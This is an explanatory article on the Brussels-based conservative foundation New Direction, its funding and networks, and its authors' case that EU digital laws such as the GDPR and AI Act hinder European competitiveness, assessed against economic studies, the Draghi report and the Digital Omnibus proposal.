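# New Direction – Foundation for European Reform and its case against EU digital regulation

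## What New Direction is and which EU laws it criticises

New Direction is a European political foundation based in Brussels. It belongs to the political family of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), which includes a European party (the ECR Party) and a group in the European Parliament (the ECR Group). The foundation publishes reports, runs courses for students and young politicians, and holds conferences for conservative and free-market organisations. Several authors it has published argue that European Union rules on digital technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), put Europe at a disadvantage to the United States and China. The EU itself began revising some of these rules in 2025.

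### The foundation, its party and its history

European political foundations are a legal form under EU law, loosely comparable to Germany's party foundations. Regulation 1141/2014, which set their basic rules, allows each European party one affiliated foundation. The foundation supports the party's aims through studies, training and debate, but the two have separate day-to-day management, governing bodies and accounts. An EU office, the Authority for European Political Parties and European Political Foundations (APPF), keeps the register of parties and foundations. The register entry, APPF's *New Direction*, lists the foundation as affiliated to the ECR Party and dates the decision to register it to September 2017.

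New Direction says it was founded in 2009 under the patronage of Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister. In *New Direction* (2024), a critical study of the foundation's networks, Ellen Rivera gives the date as 1 October 2009 and places the launch in the City of London. Some other accounts give 2010, possibly because the first executive director took up the post only in July of that year.

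British Conservatives dominated New Direction in its early years, and its founding president, Geoffrey Van Orden, was a Conservative member of the European Parliament (MEP). After Brexit, influence shifted to Poland and then to Italy. Tomasz Poręba, for many years an MEP for the Polish party Law and Justice, was president until January 2025. His successor, Nicola Procaccini, is an MEP for Giorgia Meloni's party Brothers of Italy and co-chair of the ECR Group. The foundation is legally separate from the ECR Party, but the same people can have roles in both. Procaccini's board also includes Mateusz Morawiecki, the former Polish prime minister, and Antonio Giordano, whom Rivera lists as secretary general of the ECR Party.

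The organisation was called New Direction – The Foundation for European Reform for most of its existence and is now called The Foundation for European Conservatism. A conference programme from May 2025 still used the old name, and the general assembly adopted internal rules under the new name on 16 June 2026. The foundation probably changed its name in one of two new versions of its statutes filed with the APPF, dated 18 June and 15 July 2025.

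### Money, networks and the foundation's own account

The European Parliament pays an annual grant to each foundation that qualifies. Under the 2014 regulation, as amended in 2018, it splits a tenth of the available money equally and divides the rest according to how many MEPs each affiliated party has. A grant may cover up to 95 per cent of a foundation's eligible costs, so a foundation's income depends largely on how well its party does at European elections. New Direction describes itself as partly funded by the Parliament, while Rivera writes that most of its money comes from the EU budget. New Direction states in its *Privacy Policy, Legal and Tenders* that its balance sheet, income statement and auditor's report are open to public enquiry, but it gives no figures there.

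Donations make up part of the remainder. According to its brochure for prospective donors, New Direction must name everyone who gives more than €3,000 and refuse anonymous gifts and anything above €18,000 a year from a single donor. It must also turn down money from public authorities and from private entities based outside the EU.

Rivera's study concentrates on these donations and on the foundation's associates. It appeared in a series on the transnational history of the far right, and its language is hostile throughout. It presents New Direction as a lobbying hub and a place to observe the ECR's drift to the right. It relies on public material such as audit reports, donor lists, archived websites and press investigations. According to the watchdog Follow the Money, one of Rivera's sources, New Direction collected 64 per cent of all donations to foundations of European parties in 2020 and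 42 per cent in 2021, although the ECR Group held only about a tenth of the seats in the Parliament. Follow the Money also reported in 2023 that the foundation had received €208,000 in unlawful donations since 2017 from six connected Czech companies.

Many of New Direction's donors and guests are American. Rivera names the Heritage Foundation, Americans for Tax Reform and the Atlas Network, an umbrella body for free-market think tanks. The Atlas Network gave €27,975 between 2011 and 2013. Rivera counted the organisations at a New Direction conference in Madrid in September 2023 and found that a third were American libertarian and right-wing groups. Rivera also says that foundations, unlike parties, may take money from outside the EU, but the rules in the donor brochure forbid gifts from private entities in third countries. A change in the law most likely explains the discrepancy, since the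 Atlas gifts predate the funding rules that have applied since the 2018 financial year.

One donor with a direct stake in digital policy was AT&T Belgium, a subsidiary of the American telecommunications company. It gave the permitted maximum of €12,000 every year from 2012 to 2017 and more in the next two years, and a former executive director of New Direction later moved to a senior post at AT&T. Rivera fairly cites this as an example of the revolving door between the foundation and business, but the study does not show that a donation altered any publication, and it does not cover the EU's digital laws. Rivera also describes a dispute between the older free-market conservatives of the Thatcher school and a growing national-conservative wing, which suspects free-market policy of weakening national cohesion. A foundation that includes both groups can be expected to want fewer rules for business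 while distrusting large American platforms, and its 2025 conference programme contains both attitudes.

New Direction calls itself "the intellectual home of Europe's growing conservative movement" and says it promotes the rule of law, traditional values, free markets and national sovereignty. It says its research and conferences help inform conservative lawmakers at European, national and regional level. This is close to the role the regulation sets out for any party foundation, and Rivera would hardly dispute it as a description of the work. The disagreement is about who else gains access through that work.

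New Direction's brochure and conference programme carry a disclaimer that neither the European Parliament nor the foundation takes responsibility for the opinions expressed, and that "sole liability rests with the author." An article in a New Direction magazine is therefore evidence of what its author thinks and what the foundation chose to print, but does not establish an official position. The distinction is less clear when the author runs the foundation, as Poręba did when he wrote for the magazine on AI, and in the unsigned texts that introduce conference sessions.

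### The four laws

Critics of EU digital regulation usually have four laws in mind, which the EU passed between 2016 and 2024.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations in the EU that handle personal data, and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour. These organisations need a legal ground for using the data, such as consent or a contract, and must tell people what they use it for and how long they keep it. People can demand a copy of their data and, under certain conditions, its deletion. An organisation must report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. The highest fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The law has applied since 25 May 2018. Columbia Journalism Review's *Understanding the General Data Protection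 Regulation*, a primer for publishers around the world, expected the greatest impact on technology companies and advertising networks, with significant effects on the media that depend on them.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries, from web hosts to marketplaces, social networks and search engines. The European Commission describes it as a fully harmonised framework, which means that member states may not add competing rules on the same matters. Other laws define what content is illegal, but the DSA requires hosting services to provide a way to report it and to give reasons when they remove content. Users of online platforms can challenge such decisions. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as those to elections or the protection of minors, and undergo independent audits. Fines can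 reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The largest services had to comply from August 2023, and all others from 17 February 2024.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an unusual competition law because it sets rules of conduct that apply before any abuse has been proven. It covers only "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products, and it needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from its services. It must also let business users offer their goods on other terms elsewhere. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* gives the maximum fine as 10 per cent of global annual revenue, and 20 per cent for repeat offences. The DMA began to apply on 2 May 2023, and the first six gatekeepers, including Apple, Meta and Google's owner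 Alphabet, had until March 2024 to comply.

The AI Act binds those who develop AI systems for the EU market and those who use them in their work. Its rules depend on the level of risk, an approach that *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls novel and a possible template for other states. The law bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. High-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, need risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems face light duties or none. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the danger of large-scale harm. Fines go up to €35 million or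 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for makers of general-purpose models, whichever is greater for a large company. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally set for August 2026, but later amendments postpone them.

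### What New Direction has published and staged

New Direction has a limited record on digital policy, consisting mainly of a 2021 magazine on AI and a few sessions at a 2025 conference. It also has one report on telecommunications.

New Direction commissioned Layton's undated report *Next generation telecom policy and the Digital Single Market*, which examines the telecoms industry and the EU's project of a single market for digital services. Its summary blames "EU regulator mismanagement" for a fall in Europe's share of the world's telecoms investment, from a third in 2000 to a fifth. The foundation's work on networks, a different field from the four laws above, thus already included the complaint that regulation reduces investment in Europe.

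New Direction's magazine *Artificial Intelligence* contains sixteen articles. Poręba's preface divides them into those on AI's opportunities and those on the EU's approach to it, and asserts that the EU is falling behind other advanced economies. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later won a Nobel prize, wrote about whether AI creates or destroys jobs. Other articles cover medicine, adult education and voice recognition. About a third of the titles concern what the EU should do. Some of these articles are by politicians close to the foundation, including Roberts Zīle, a Latvian MEP in the ECR Group who is now the foundation's executive vice-president.

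Pieter Cleppe's article on the AI Act is the only one whose title names any of the four laws, and it predicts that the law will stifle innovation. Cleppe was writing about a draft. The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and the final text came three years later. The magazine also came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and legislators then added rules for general-purpose models. Not every contributor wants less regulation. Elisabeth Braw of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cites the GDPR as the source of the EU's standing as a "regulatory superpower" and wants the EU to draft global standards for AI.

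The conference was Think Tank Central, which New Direction calls its flagship event of the year. It took place at a Brussels hotel on 20 and 21 May 2025 under the title "Freedom in a Changing World". According to the programme (New Direction, 2025), more than 60 organisations from over 20 countries were involved. Most sessions were round tables. An MEP introduced each one, invited organisations made opening statements, and the audience then joined in, with five minutes for each speaker. Americans for Tax Reform and its sister organisation, the Tholos Foundation, hosted a lunch at which think tanks presented their work to one another.

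Three sessions on the second day related to digital policy. One dealt with European industrial policy and started from the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered to the Commission in September 2024. Another, "Digital Freedom and Big Tech Regulation", concerned free speech on social media, and the former Polish prime minister Beata Szydło was scheduled to open it. The third, "AI vs Human beings – Risks and Opportunities", ran at the same time as the second. None of the three descriptions in the programme mentions the GDPR, the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act by name.

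There is no known New Direction report from after 2021 on the GDPR, the DSA or the DMA. Some may exist, because the foundation says it publishes numerous reports every year in eight languages. Digital policy is not among its standing concerns. None of the eight current and four past projects it lists is about technology; they range from a summer university to the monitoring of war crimes in Ukraine.

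## The argument that EU digital laws hold Europe back

The economic case against EU digital rules comes mainly from three articles in New Direction's 2021 magazine, by Zīle, Poręba and Elmārs Kehris, an economist who was then a doctoral student in Riga. Together, the articles argue that Europe trails the United States and China in AI, that its own rules are a main cause, and that lighter rules would help it catch up. Few critics dispute that Europe trails, but they disagree about why and about how much changing the rules could achieve.

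### How far Europe trails

Zīle relies mostly on investment figures. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from under $5 billion in 2015 to more than $23.5 billion in 2020, when the EU total was $2 billion. Only six of the 100 leading AI start-ups on a 2021 list by the research firm CB Insights came from the EU. Kehris adds an estimate from the European Investment Bank that the EU needed another €10 billion a year to keep up in AI and blockchain.

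Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about twelve times the 2020 figure. *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, reports that European AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion in 2024 and American ones $80.8 billion, a ratio of about one to six. Zīle's figures give a ratio of one to twelve, but the gap has not necessarily narrowed, because Bruegel counts only funding for start-ups and Zīle counts all private investment. The OECD's estimate for the EU is far higher, at about €257 billion in 2023, but it includes public money, and 41 per cent of it is spending on skills.

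Europe does better in research. Elisabeth Braw's article in the same magazine puts the EU's share of the world's AI papers in 2017 at 25.5 per cent, close behind China's 27.7 per cent. Europe is weaker at turning research into companies. According to Bruegel, only four of the world's top 50 technology companies in 2024 were European.

### The estimate of €30 billion

Zīle thinks a "zero risk bias" in Brussels, a wish to eliminate every risk whatever the wider consequences, creates a poor climate for investment. Kehris considers the AI Act's sorting of systems by risk reasonable, but expects the paperwork to hurt European start-ups and smaller firms more than foreign technology giants. China wanted half of all new cars sold in 2025 to have the hardware for self-driving, and Poręba warns that the EU may never catch up if it keeps concentrating on regulation.

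The timing weakens this explanation. Zīle's investment figures end in 2020, and the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. Of the four laws, only the GDPR applied while the gap Zīle describes was opening. The AI Act could at most widen an existing gap. Zīle's main figure is a forecast of such an effect, with the draft law costing the European economy more than €30 billion over five years and reducing investments by 20 per cent.

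The forecast comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), which Benjamin Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller puts the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and expects AI investment to fall by almost 20 per cent. Zīle leaves out the word "AI", so the predicted fall in investment sounds much broader.

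In a study for the Commission, the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners had estimated that a company meeting none of the draft law's requirements would have to spend an extra 17 per cent on an AI system to comply. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) concludes that Mueller probably multiplied this 17 per cent by a high forecast of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. That investment would have to be about €182 billion to produce €31 billion in costs.

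CEPS objects that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Its study assumed that 10 per cent of AI systems were high-risk, and the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent. With 10 per cent, the same multiplication gives about €3.1 billion over five years, and the Commission's range gives roughly €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. Even these figures are probably too high, since many companies already meet some of the requirements in their normal work, such as making sure a system is accurate.

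Mueller's study also supports Zīle's warning about prohibitive costs for small firms. It estimates that one high-risk product could cost up to €400,000, about 40 per cent of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. Most of this is for a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. CEPS had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. It suspects that Mueller added the yearly maintenance cost to the higher set-up figure. A company that already has a system would pay much less. CEPS concedes that the expense matters for small firms, and a start-up without a system would face most of it.

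Mueller's defence, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), was that everything depends on the share of systems that count as high-risk. That is correct, but Mueller's figure is hard to accept. The study treated more than a third of the economy outside finance as high-risk, whereas the draft law listed particular uses within each sector. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not other teaching software. The official numbers are also disputable. Commission staff left quality management systems out of their assessment, reasoning that most AI companies already had them. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* criticises the Commission's analysis and also comments on Mueller's.

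The predicted fall in investment has less support than the cost figure. An extra cost of 17 per cent is not evidence of how companies would respond, and a fall of almost a fifth in all AI investment is implausible if only about a tenth of systems bear that cost.

A better argument for Zīle's side is that compliance is only part of the burden. Mueller's €31 billion estimate leaves out investments that companies never make and founders who move abroad. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* gives an example from education: the AI Act bans using AI to infer students' emotions and adapt to their frustration, and the GDPR makes it hard to justify recording everything they do. An estimate of paperwork cannot include the products that nobody builds or the harm to students that the ban may prevent.

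The industry association DIGITALEUROPE has since put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, a figure between the two positions, in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. This is less than a third of Mueller's figure for 2025, but three times what his figure would be if only a tenth of systems were high-risk. The association estimates that EU cybersecurity rules cost €60.2 billion a year, so the AI Act is a small part of the total even by the industry's own estimates. Amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so all these figures remain forecasts for those systems.

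### What researchers have measured under the GDPR

The GDPR offers better evidence, because it has applied since 2018 and economists can compare markets before and after it took effect. Aridor, Che and Salz (2021), one of the studies Bruegel cites, used data from a large intermediary in online travel to compare websites inside and outside the EU. Once European sites had to ask for consent to tracking, the intermediary lost 12.5 per cent of the consumers in its data, and advertising revenue fell. The consumers who consented provided more valuable information, which made up for part of the loss.

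Other studies suggest that the GDPR favoured large firms. Peukert and colleagues (2022), also cited by Bruegel, found that the market for web technology services became more concentrated after the law took effect, probably because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Compliance is estimated to cost up to €500,000 a year for a small or medium-sized company and up to €10 million for a large organisation, but the large organisation can spread the cost over far more customers. This is good evidence for what Kehris expected of the AI Act.

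The effect on innovation is mixed. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) review the research for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project. One study in their review, by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), links the GDPR to weaker venture investment in the EU than in the United States, though only in the short run. Another, by Blind, Niebel and Rammer, suggests that the law reduced radical innovation and moved resources towards smaller improvements. Bruegel cites work by Martin and colleagues (2019) showing that the GDPR steered start-ups in data-intensive sectors towards software that protects privacy.

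These findings make it hard to argue that the GDPR had no economic cost, but they do not show how much of Europe's lag in AI the law explains. Lost advertising revenue in online travel is very different from a shortage of large AI companies, and most of the results concern the law's early years.

### Finance, skills and other explanations

In an article that New Direction reprinted in the magazine, Mia Hoffmann and Laura Nurski, then at Bruegel, argue instead that shortages of skills, data and finance hold back European AI. They distinguish between research, product development and adoption by ordinary firms. Europe has an excellent base of academic researchers, but the top AI firms in the EU employ on average less than half as many AI researchers as those in the United States. In a 2020 Commission survey, four-fifths of EU companies called the lack of skilled workers a critical barrier to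 adopting AI, and more than half said a lack of internal data was an obstacle.

Hoffmann and Nurski identify finance as the most serious constraint. In 2020, EU start-ups received less than a quarter as much venture capital as Chinese start-ups and less than a tenth as much as American ones. Hoffmann and Nurski recommend tax deductions or subsidies for companies that adopt AI, adult education, and the digitisation of business and public administration, but do not recommend lighter regulation.

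Zīle could answer that regulation affects finance, because investors avoid markets where they expect heavy rules. The study by Jia, Jin and Wagman gives this reply some support. The GDPR may also worsen the shortage of data, though Hoffmann and Nurski attribute that shortage mainly to Europe's slow digitisation. On their account, regulation is therefore one of several influences on investment.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, traces the success of American technology companies to features of the American legal and technological system that the EU has not managed to copy. These include a single large market, deep capital markets, lenient bankruptcy laws, and an ability to attract talent from abroad. On this view, Europe could keep its digital rules and still become more innovative if it reformed these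 other areas. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts this argument with that of the American vice president, JD Vance, who told an international AI summit in early 2025 that heavy regulation had made the EU "late to the race".

The best reply to Bradford is that the gap can have more than one cause. Shallow capital markets may explain most of it while the GDPR still makes it worse. EU institutions can also change rules more easily than attitudes to risk or national bankruptcy laws. Meyers and de Streel, who cite Bradford's article, nevertheless see growing evidence that the costs of much regulation exceed its benefits in practice, and they think this is more likely for digital rules than for environmental ones. Digital technology changes faster, and important products can come from firms that no regulator was watching, as ChatGPT did. Bradford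 gives good reasons to doubt that regulation is the main cause, but the broader claim that regulation and innovation need not conflict depends on how a particular law works.

Bruegel asks what the EU gets in return for the cost of regulation. In its framework, regulation can produce productivity and what it calls digital fairness, which includes privacy, safety and security. Reforming a badly designed law can increase both, which is an efficiency effect. Once the law is as efficient as possible, more of one means less of the other. A reform that gives up some protection for growth, or the reverse, has a distributive effect because some people gain and others lose.

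Mario Draghi has said that the GDPR raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. Bruegel answers that the law is meant to do this, since it requires companies to process no more personal data than they need. If Europeans value privacy more than Americans do, as some surveys suggest, part of the gap reflects that preference, and better drafting cannot remove it. Bruegel considers regulation only one contributor to Europe's problems, and "probably not the most important".

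A defender of Zīle can accept this framework and still object that voters were never told what the rules would cost the economy. Bruegel itself examined the impact assessments for 14 significant digital proposals since 2019 and found that none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth. A general preference for privacy does not show how much income people would give up for it. Bruegel also agrees that some rules are unnecessary. For example, it doubts that the AI Act needs to require accuracy from high-risk systems, because developers already compete on accuracy.

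### What lighter rules could change

Removing some regulation might be worthwhile even if it is a smaller cause of the gap than Zīle believes. Meyers and de Streel think that poorly designed rules keep small firms out of markets and divert money from research. They recommend rules that set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them, with official guidance as a safe but optional way to comply. However, they reject deregulation as a general cure.

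EU legislators hoped that the GDPR would create a European industry in privacy-enhancing technologies, which let companies use data while revealing less about individuals. But many of these tools came from the United States, which now leads the field. Meyers and de Streel attribute this to the greater supply of risk capital there and to labour laws that make it cheaper to abandon a failed project. Repealing the GDPR would not change either of these differences.

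Some rules also make innovation easier. In the early 1990s European regulation required mobile networks to use one technical standard, GSM, while American operators used several competing ones. Nokia and Ericsson built on GSM to become world leaders. The DMA is supposed to help newcomers by requiring large platforms to open up. App developers should gain access to more smartphone functions, and other payment services should be able to use the phone's payment chip. Meyers and de Streel caution that these benefits are not guaranteed and that many of the biggest beneficiaries so far are American. Still, a European start-up that depends on access to a gatekeeper's platform would be worse off without the law.

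Loosening the rules only partly also carries a risk. Research on environmental rules often finds that innovation rises and then falls as rules become stricter. Very strict rules drive firms out of the market, while very weak ones give them paperwork but little reason to change. A reform that keeps the paperwork but removes the substantive requirements could combine the disadvantages of both.

The way the laws interact is a more promising target. In a study for the European Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find that each law is well targeted by itself but that the combination is very complex. A company may have to satisfy the AI Act, the GDPR and cybersecurity law for the same product. Legislators could reduce that burden by making the laws fit together, without giving up the protections each one provides.

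Poręba, Zīle and Kehris, writing in New Direction's magazine, all want more than lighter rules. Poręba wants "ambitious funding" for self-driving cars. Zīle asks for more research money with fewer conditions, more university courses in AI, and a genuine single market for digital services and capital. Kehris argues that the EU budget includes too little for AI and wants more technical education. These proposals are similar to those of Hoffmann and Nurski, and they are easier to defend than the claim that deregulation would be enough. But they also weaken the case for treating regulation as the main problem, because many of them are unrelated to it.

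### Free speech and the large platforms

The magazine deals with AI and, briefly, data protection. The DSA and the DMA raise a different question, about the power of companies that already dominate their markets, and New Direction's 2025 conference took a different tone on it. The programme's description of the session "Digital Freedom and Big Tech Regulation" refers to users banned by social media platforms and concludes that large technology companies "cannot be trusted on the issue of free speech". It also accuses the platforms of biasing their algorithms against conservative voices, and mentions the spread of disinformation as a further question. The listed speakers included representatives of the Heritage Foundation and of the Media Research Center, an American group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the news.

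This distrust is hard to reconcile with a simple case for deregulation. If a platform cannot be trusted to treat its users fairly, leaving it unregulated does not solve the problem. The DSA gives users rights to an explanation and an appeal, which a conservative who had lost an account would want, and repeal would leave the decision to the company alone. The DMA aims to help rivals compete with the largest platforms, and users who dislike one platform's policy need alternatives.

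A conservative critic could reply that the DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks may lead large platforms to remove lawful opinions for fear of a fine. On this reasoning, the EU should keep the DSA's user rights and cut back the duties that encourage removal. This position is consistent, but it calls for selective reform of the DSA and gives no reason to weaken the DMA.

The programme does not settle the question. A session on industrial policy earlier the same morning, with Kehris among the participants, was about which regulation the EU could remove to improve competitiveness. A parallel session, which Zīle was due to help open, covered the disagreement between conservatives who want lower tariffs and less regulation and those who want the state to protect industry. Meyers and de Streel suggest that legislators should be sceptical when large, established companies ask for deregulation and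 smaller, younger ones oppose it, a test that would suit both groups of conservatives.

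## The Draghi report and the simplification of EU digital law

The session on industrial policy at New Direction's 2025 conference started from the Draghi report. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had asked Draghi for it in September 2023, and the Commission says its own programme includes many of the report's recommendations. New Direction's magazine on AI came out three years before the report, so Zīle, Poręba and Kehris did not take their argument from Draghi. He agrees with them on some points, but he gives regulation a smaller role and proposes remedies that many national conservatives would find hard to accept.

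### What Draghi says about digital rules

In *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi (2024) counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He writes that the EU's "regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation". Many of the laws are precautionary, prescribing business practices to prevent harm that may never occur. His example is the AI Act, which sets extra duties for general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power that some leading models had already passed when he wrote.

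Draghi mainly objects to how member states apply the GDPR. He finds its implementation so fragmented that it undermines the EU's digital goals. For example, the law contains options for using patient data in health research, but countries have adopted them unevenly, and drug companies cannot access many electronic records. According to *Draghi competition report*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, he considers the ambitions behind the GDPR and the AI Act praiseworthy in principle. He asks for simpler rules, uniform application of the GDPR and an end to its overlaps with the AI Act.

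Draghi's report compares the roughly 13,000 acts the EU passed between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions passed at federal level in the United States. Draghi concedes that differences between the legal systems obscure the comparison. It also leaves out American state laws and counts a minor technical act the same as the GDPR. The report's more useful evidence is an analysis of 13 EU laws by the employers' federation BusinessEurope. It found duplication across 169 requirements, of which 29 per cent differed from one law to another and 11 per cent were plainly inconsistent. Removing such inconsistencies need not reduce anyone's protection.

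### Finance, energy and a divided market

Draghi traces Europe's weakness in technology to an industrial structure that has hardly changed in twenty years. Carmakers still spend the most on research in Europe, while software and digital companies have overtaken them in the United States. Outside the main digital sectors, productivity grew about as fast in the EU as in the United States between 2000 and 2019.

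Finance is part of the problem, since funds in the EU raise 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, against 52 per cent in the United States. But Draghi doubts that a shortage of capital is the original cause, because companies that face different rules in every member state have weaker growth prospects and so seek less funding. Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. This gives some support to Zīle's view that regulation drives investment away. Many of the barriers are national, however, and removing them would require more common European law. Draghi suggests a voluntary EU-wide rulebook for innovative companies, covering corporate law, insolvency and parts of labour and tax law.

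Energy prices are another cause. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones and four to five times as much for natural gas. The report's foreword attributes the gap mainly to Europe's lack of natural resources, and also to market rules, high taxes and the profits of financial traders.

Draghi's largest remedy is additional investment, of which he estimates the EU needs at least €750 billion to €800 billion a year, or 4.4 to 4.7 per cent of its 2023 GDP. The Marshall Plan, by comparison, amounted to 1 to 2 per cent. Private investors have historically supplied about four-fifths of productive investment in Europe, but he does not expect them to finance this increase without public support. He therefore wants member states, under stricter fiscal rules, to keep borrowing jointly for common projects, as they did for the pandemic recovery fund. He would also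 reform the EU's research programme and then double its budget to €200 billion over seven years.

Draghi's proposals on regulation are more modest than these. They include a Commission vice-president for simplification, a 25 per cent cut in reporting duties, and a cut of up to 50 per cent for small and medium-sized firms. He also wants the EU to examine how digital rules affect small companies, so that it can exempt them from rules that only large companies can follow.

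### How New Direction read the report

New Direction introduced the panel in the conference programme by stating that the Draghi report "demonstrates that over regulation and high taxes have destroyed competitiveness." It then asked which fiscal tools the EU could use and which regulations the EU could remove. Alexandr Vondra, a Czech MEP and one of the foundation's vice-presidents, was due to open the discussion. Besides Kehris, the speakers included Dan Mitchell of the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, an American group that opposes international limits on tax competition.

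Draghi partly supports the claim about regulation. In the foreword, he calls the burdens that the EU keeps adding "self-defeating" for digital companies. But "destroyed" is far too strong, since Draghi also writes in the report that Europe has the foundations of a highly competitive economy. The panel description also leaves out the other causes he gives.

The claim about taxes has little basis in Draghi's diagnosis. In the foreword he cites high taxes as one reason energy is expensive, and in the chapter on innovation he criticizes the cost of complying with different national tax systems. Neither is a claim that taxes in general have ruined European companies. Draghi also wants to preserve the welfare state, which he considers critical while technology disrupts people's jobs. Lower taxes might still encourage investment, but that argument needs evidence from outside his report.

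Several of Draghi's remedies conflict with the national sovereignty that New Direction says it promotes. He would extend majority voting to all policy areas in the Council, where ministers of the member states meet, which would end the remaining national vetoes. His proposed joint borrowing would commit member states to common debt, and a single European regulator would supervise the securities markets. Joint debt was a difficult proposal even for the Commission. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that when journalists asked Commission President von der Leyen how to pay for new projects, she did not react to the idea of joint debt and spoke of new EU revenue and higher national contributions.

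Draghi is close to the conservatives in thinking that the Commission legislates too much and that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job themselves, the principle of subsidiarity. Only nine of the 39 national parliaments or chambers formally objected to an EU proposal on these grounds in 2023, and he wants to strengthen their scrutiny. An ECR politician could consistently accept this proposal and reject joint debt, but would then be accepting a small part of Draghi's programme and rejecting most of his investment plan.

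Draghi became more critical of the rules after New Direction's conference. Markeviciute (2025) reported for EU Tech Loop and Euronews that, at a Commission event in September 2025, he called for deeper reform of the GDPR and a pause for the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Draghi Dilemma* accepts the 2024 report's criticism of uneven implementation but treats the September speech as a more pointed attack. The panel description therefore exaggerated the 2024 report, though Draghi later moved closer to the panel description's position on regulation.

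### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

On the day of that speech, the Commission asked for evidence on simplifying digital law. Its stated aim was to cut administrative costs "without compromising the objectives of the underlying rules", according to *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a note for the European Parliament's research service. Simplification in this sense makes rules clearer or cheaper for companies to follow while people keep the same protection, whereas deregulation removes some of that protection. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, contains elements of both.

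One of its two main proposals, the AI Omnibus, would amend the AI Act. The other would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies and cyber incident reporting, and repeal four older laws on data and online platforms. A separate proposal in the package would create digital "business wallets" for companies.

The most disputed change concerns what counts as personal data. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the person it concerns. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes and pass the records to a software company that does not have the key. If the company could not reasonably work out who the patients were, it could use the records without following the GDPR, but the hospital would still have to follow it.

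The proposal would also make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data by clarifying that they can rely on their "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their purposes against people's rights but not to obtain consent. The German internet industry association eco (2026) welcomes this change and the new definition, saying they increase legal certainty. It also supports moving the cookie rules into the GDPR, so that companies no longer have to consult a separate directive.

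Other changes affect what people can find out. Under the proposal, an organisation could refuse a request for a copy of personal data, or charge a fee, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcome a clearer rule on abuse but want it to depend on abusive intent. They are right, because an employee may need such a copy as evidence in a dispute over dismissal, which is an honest use of the right even though it has little to do with data protection. Organisations could also omit privacy notices in limited situations.

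Critics say these changes go too far. In a statement reported by RTÉ, the digital rights network EDRi called the package a "massive reopening of EU’s core digital protections". It objected that companies could access data on people's devices without permission in several new cases. A planned signal for refusing tracking would apply only after two years and would not cover many media sites. *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the Commission went far beyond the "targeted modifications" it had promised. In June 2026 civil society groups made a similar case in an *Open letter to the Council of the European Union* (2026), adding that parts of the proposal would reduce legal certainty. This is a serious objection to a law meant to simplify the rules, because a company unsure whether its data are personal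 may need more legal advice than before.

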